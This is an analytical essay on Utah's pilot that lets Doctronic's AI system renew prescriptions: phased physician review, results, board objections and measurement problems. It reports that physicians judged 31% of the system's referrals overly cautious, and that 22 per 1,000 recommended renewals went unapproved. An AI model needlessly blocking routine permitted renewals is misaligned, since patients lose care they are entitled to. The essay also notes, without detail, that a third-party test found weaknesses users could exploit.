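Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a contract based on this kind of staged trust, though it isn't legally a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it with the company in October 2025. For 12 months, the division agrees not to enforce certain laws, including the one against practising without a licence, as long as the system only renews prescriptions in the way the company proposed. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

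### The act, the exclusions and the triggers

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. Next it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, recent illness and other medicines. If it assesses a renewal as appropriate, it sends the order to the patient's pharmacy with a note that it came from an AI system.

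The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries in nine classes. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. It also limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician.

The system must hand a case to a doctor if it finds a prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, if the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one.

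Several of these triggers depend on the system's own judgement. Ordinary software can compare two doses, but recognising a case as complex can require understanding, for example, why a new antifungal matters to a patient on simvastatin. A system that doesn't understand this will approve the renewal and, for the same reason, fail to call a doctor. A pharmacist might still catch the mistake, at least if the patient gets both drugs from the same pharmacy.

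### Three phases without a pass mark

The three phases in the published agreement correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 of the entrustment scale for trainees.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

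The agreement sets how much evidence the first two phases must produce, but it sets no numerical target for any of the measures. In phase one, the company measures how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the order reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

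According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical system ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it moves to lighter supervision, and the office must approve Doctronic's move to phase two. The published agreement sets no pass mark for that move, so the decision is left to the office's judgment.

A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, is more explicit. The company's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

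Accounts of Doctronic's second phase conflict. Like the agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a clinician reviewing each prescription soon after the system issues it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of only 10% of cases. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't include a reduction to 10%, so the full review probably still applies. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions and reviewers found no errors, full review would cap the error rate at about 0.3% by the zero-failure formula, while a 10% check would cap it at about 3%.

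Even the full version doesn't meet the earlier example's standard of one error in 2,000. If all 1,250 reviews in the first two phases found no errors, the cap on the error rate would be about 0.24%, nearly five times too high. Physicians would need roughly 4,750 more clean reviews, which would take 47,500 renewals if they sampled 10% in phase three, or 95,000 if they sampled 5%. A system that errs exactly once in 2,000 renewals would make between 24 and 48 errors in that time, and the physicians would probably see only two or three of them.

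### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. This table shows the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare as counts per 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second approved | 43 |
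| System recommended renewal, and neither physician approved | 22 |
| System sent the case to a doctor, who agreed with that | 193 |
| System sent the case to a doctor, who found it overly cautious | 87 |

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The system declined or escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those decisions right and 31% overly cautious.

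The 87 cautious referrals are minor mistakes. The 22 renewals that neither physician approved are more worrying, because in phase three most of them would go straight to a pharmacy. They make up 3% of the recommended renewals, which is 60 times the threshold of one in 2,000.

The 22 cases were disagreements, not injuries. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that physicians who didn't agree at first wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between none and "minor-to-moderate". About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

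All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the outcome. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a new antifungal, the physician would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well the system uses information than of how well it collects it.

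Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which referrals were overly cautious. That could replace some unnecessary referrals with unsafe renewals. The company's proposal describes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but the agreement doesn't require an updated system to return to phase one. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, similarly worries that vendors may change a tool substantially after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

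### When physicians disagree with each other

A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement figure from 91% but never lower it.

The figures still allow a rough estimate of how often two physicians would agree. If the second physician is as demanding as the first, each would question 9 renewals in 100. They both question the same 3, so each would question 6 that the other would not. They would disagree about 12 renewals and agree about 88. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

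That is a respectable result for the system's average performance, but it makes low error rates almost impossible to verify by counting disagreements. If physicians caught every bad renewal but also questioned 3% of the good ones, a perfect system would have a disagreement rate of 3%, and a system that errs once in 2,000 renewals would have a rate of 3.05%. Telling the two apart would take more than 300,000 reviews, even if the state knew the 3% exactly. A system that errs ten times as often would still have a rate of only about 3.5%.

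The state therefore has to grade disagreements as well as count them. According to the Department of Commerce, reviewers analyse each one and score its risk with an established academic method. This helps with false alarms but not with errors that the physician and the system share. Testing the system on invented patients would help with shared errors, if the examiner chose cases whose answer no physician would dispute, such as someone on simvastatin who mentions posaconazole only in passing. These tests wouldn't show how often such patients turn up, but they could show whether the system asks the right question.

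### 250 prescriptions in each group

The most important amendment changed how the 250 cases in phase one are counted. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the whole pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after reaching 250 of its own. On 8 January, Medical Economics (2026) described a review of 250 decisions per drug class. The published agreement still counted the first 250 patients overall at that time, so the company may have followed the stricter rule before the contract required it.

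The zero-failure formula shows why the change matters. If 250 reviews are all clean, the overall error rate is probably below about 1.2%. If those 250 are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has only 25, which caps its error rate at about 11%. (The drug list has nine classes, which may be the groups.)

Real requests won't be spread evenly across drug classes. The class for drugs that prevent blood clots, for example, contains only five of the 192 drugs. If it attracted 2% of requests, the old rule would have let it advance after about five reviews. Five reviews without an error rule out only error rates above 45%. Under the new rule, the class needs 250 reviews of its own, by which point the system would have handled about 12,500 requests. Rarer drugs therefore rightly stay under supervision for longer.

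The amendment doesn't solve every problem with the sample. Renewals are grouped by the drug the patient wants to renew, but with simvastatin the danger often comes from another drug. A group could reach 250 clean renewals without including a patient who had just started an antifungal. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence somewhat, because renewals for the same patient with the same list of medicines aren't independent tests. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

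These caps also assume that reviewers find no errors. If reviewers requested more information on 3% of even perfect renewals, and every request counted as an error, a group would have less than a 0.1% chance of 250 clean reviews in a row. The state can use the formula only if it counts a narrower category as errors, such as renewals that could cause serious harm.

### The board's objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its request, signed by 11 of its 14 members, to halt the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It also argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose if necessary, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

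The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot. It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was checking every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. It also said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

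This is a good answer about phase one, but the board objected mainly to a system that would eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy came closer to answering this in its May memorandum. It pointed out that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation.

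The two sides were therefore partly making different comparisons. The board compared the system with a careful doctor, and the office compared it with the way renewals often happen. The office's comparison is more useful for estimating whether patients would be better off, especially the 22% of Utah adults who, by one estimate it cites, have no primary care provider. Some of them might otherwise run out of tablets. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, because a safe decision often depends on what has changed since the last visit. Careless handling of renewals today also doesn't show that an AI system would be safe, since both could miss the same drug interaction.

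Clinicians' criticism changed the pilot. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before renewing certain anti-clotting drugs, and a physician visit after about 90 days. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, have since come off the list. In the memorandum, the office also asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

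The office reasoned in its memorandum that full health records matter less because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument looks weak because the office also recommended laboratory tests for patients taking either of two drugs on the list: rivaroxaban, which prevents clots, and chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure.

Outside criticism continued in June, when the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight. By about August, the office and the board had set up a joint working group, which now discusses new proposals before approval.

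### The position in December 2026

Seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. No public report seems to show that any medication group has advanced since. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office had said that continuing would require a new decision. No such decision appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the pilot is still running. By the summer, the state had also begun an independent review of the company's data, but the results don't seem to be public either.

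Utah has also approved AI systems that do more than renew prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one that issues first prescriptions for acne and one that provides care plans for pelvic floor therapy, along with another renewal service. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) notes that these pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

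The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health 12 months to run its acne system, starting the day the company offers it to customers. The system may diagnose milder acne in adults and prescribe topical treatments. Rules called hard stops block or escalate other cases, such as severe acne or a pregnant patient.

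In Utah, two independent physicians must at first approve every prescription renewal from an AI system. The system becomes eligible for weekly reviews after the fact once physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stops in hundreds of cases. Later, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event brings back full review.

These rules are clearer than Doctronic's, but "no missed hard stops" should be reported with the number of cases that triggered one. If one patient in ten triggers a hard stop, 300 cases include about 30 chances to miss one. Zero misses would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 10%. Examiners could establish a much lower limit by testing the system on invented patients who all trigger a hard stop.

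The state says that none of these agreements is an endorsement and that "the evidence we require rises with the risk". This is the right principle, and it matches the threshold worked out from the harms of error, but the published numbers follow it only loosely. The office says that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one, yet the agreement rate is 95% for the acne system and 98% for Legion's renewals. The lower rate might still be reasonable, because a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong decision about an antidepressant, and two physicians check the acne system. But the office would have to estimate those harms to justify the numbers.

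The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots. The evaluators will vet future proposals, which should reduce the dependence on companies' own physicians. The state's slides list a full physician-style licence, with a "digital residency", as one possible long-term model.

### Agreement without understanding

Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review the system's clinical reasoning and the accuracy of the medication history it takes, which is the closest the agreement comes to grading understanding. The system must also log every decision point. But the benchmarks count approvals, agreement and completed orders, and the reported results include no separate score for reasoning.

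Agreement is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because most requests are routine. In the table of results, the first physician would apparently have renewed about 742 of 1,000 prescriptions: the 655 approvals plus the 87 referrals that seemed overly cautious. A program that approved everything would have agreed with that physician about 74% of the time, while Doctronic's system agreed about 85% of the time. The 11-point difference is evidence that the system can distinguish between cases, but an agreement rate means little without this kind of baseline.

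The company's application describes a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which Doctronic's system and the clinicians gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, but their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. So in at least 18% of cases, they disagreed about the most likely diagnosis but chose compatible treatments. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since several illnesses call for rest and fluids. But a reviewer who looks only at the treatment can't tell whether the system has understood the illness.

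On an ability-based account, good decisions across varied cases are still some evidence of understanding within the range of those cases. Decisions on altered cases, such as the same patient with pravastatin in place of simvastatin, would be better evidence. A third party has already tried to make the system fail and found potential weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but typical users forget to mention drugs, use brand names and give the important detail in the middle of a long story.

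For renewals, the state could reasonably require only that the system take the right action and have a reliable way to call a doctor. The acne system is less likely to choose the right treatment through faulty reasoning, because it also has to make the diagnosis, and a rash that only looks like acne may need a different treatment.
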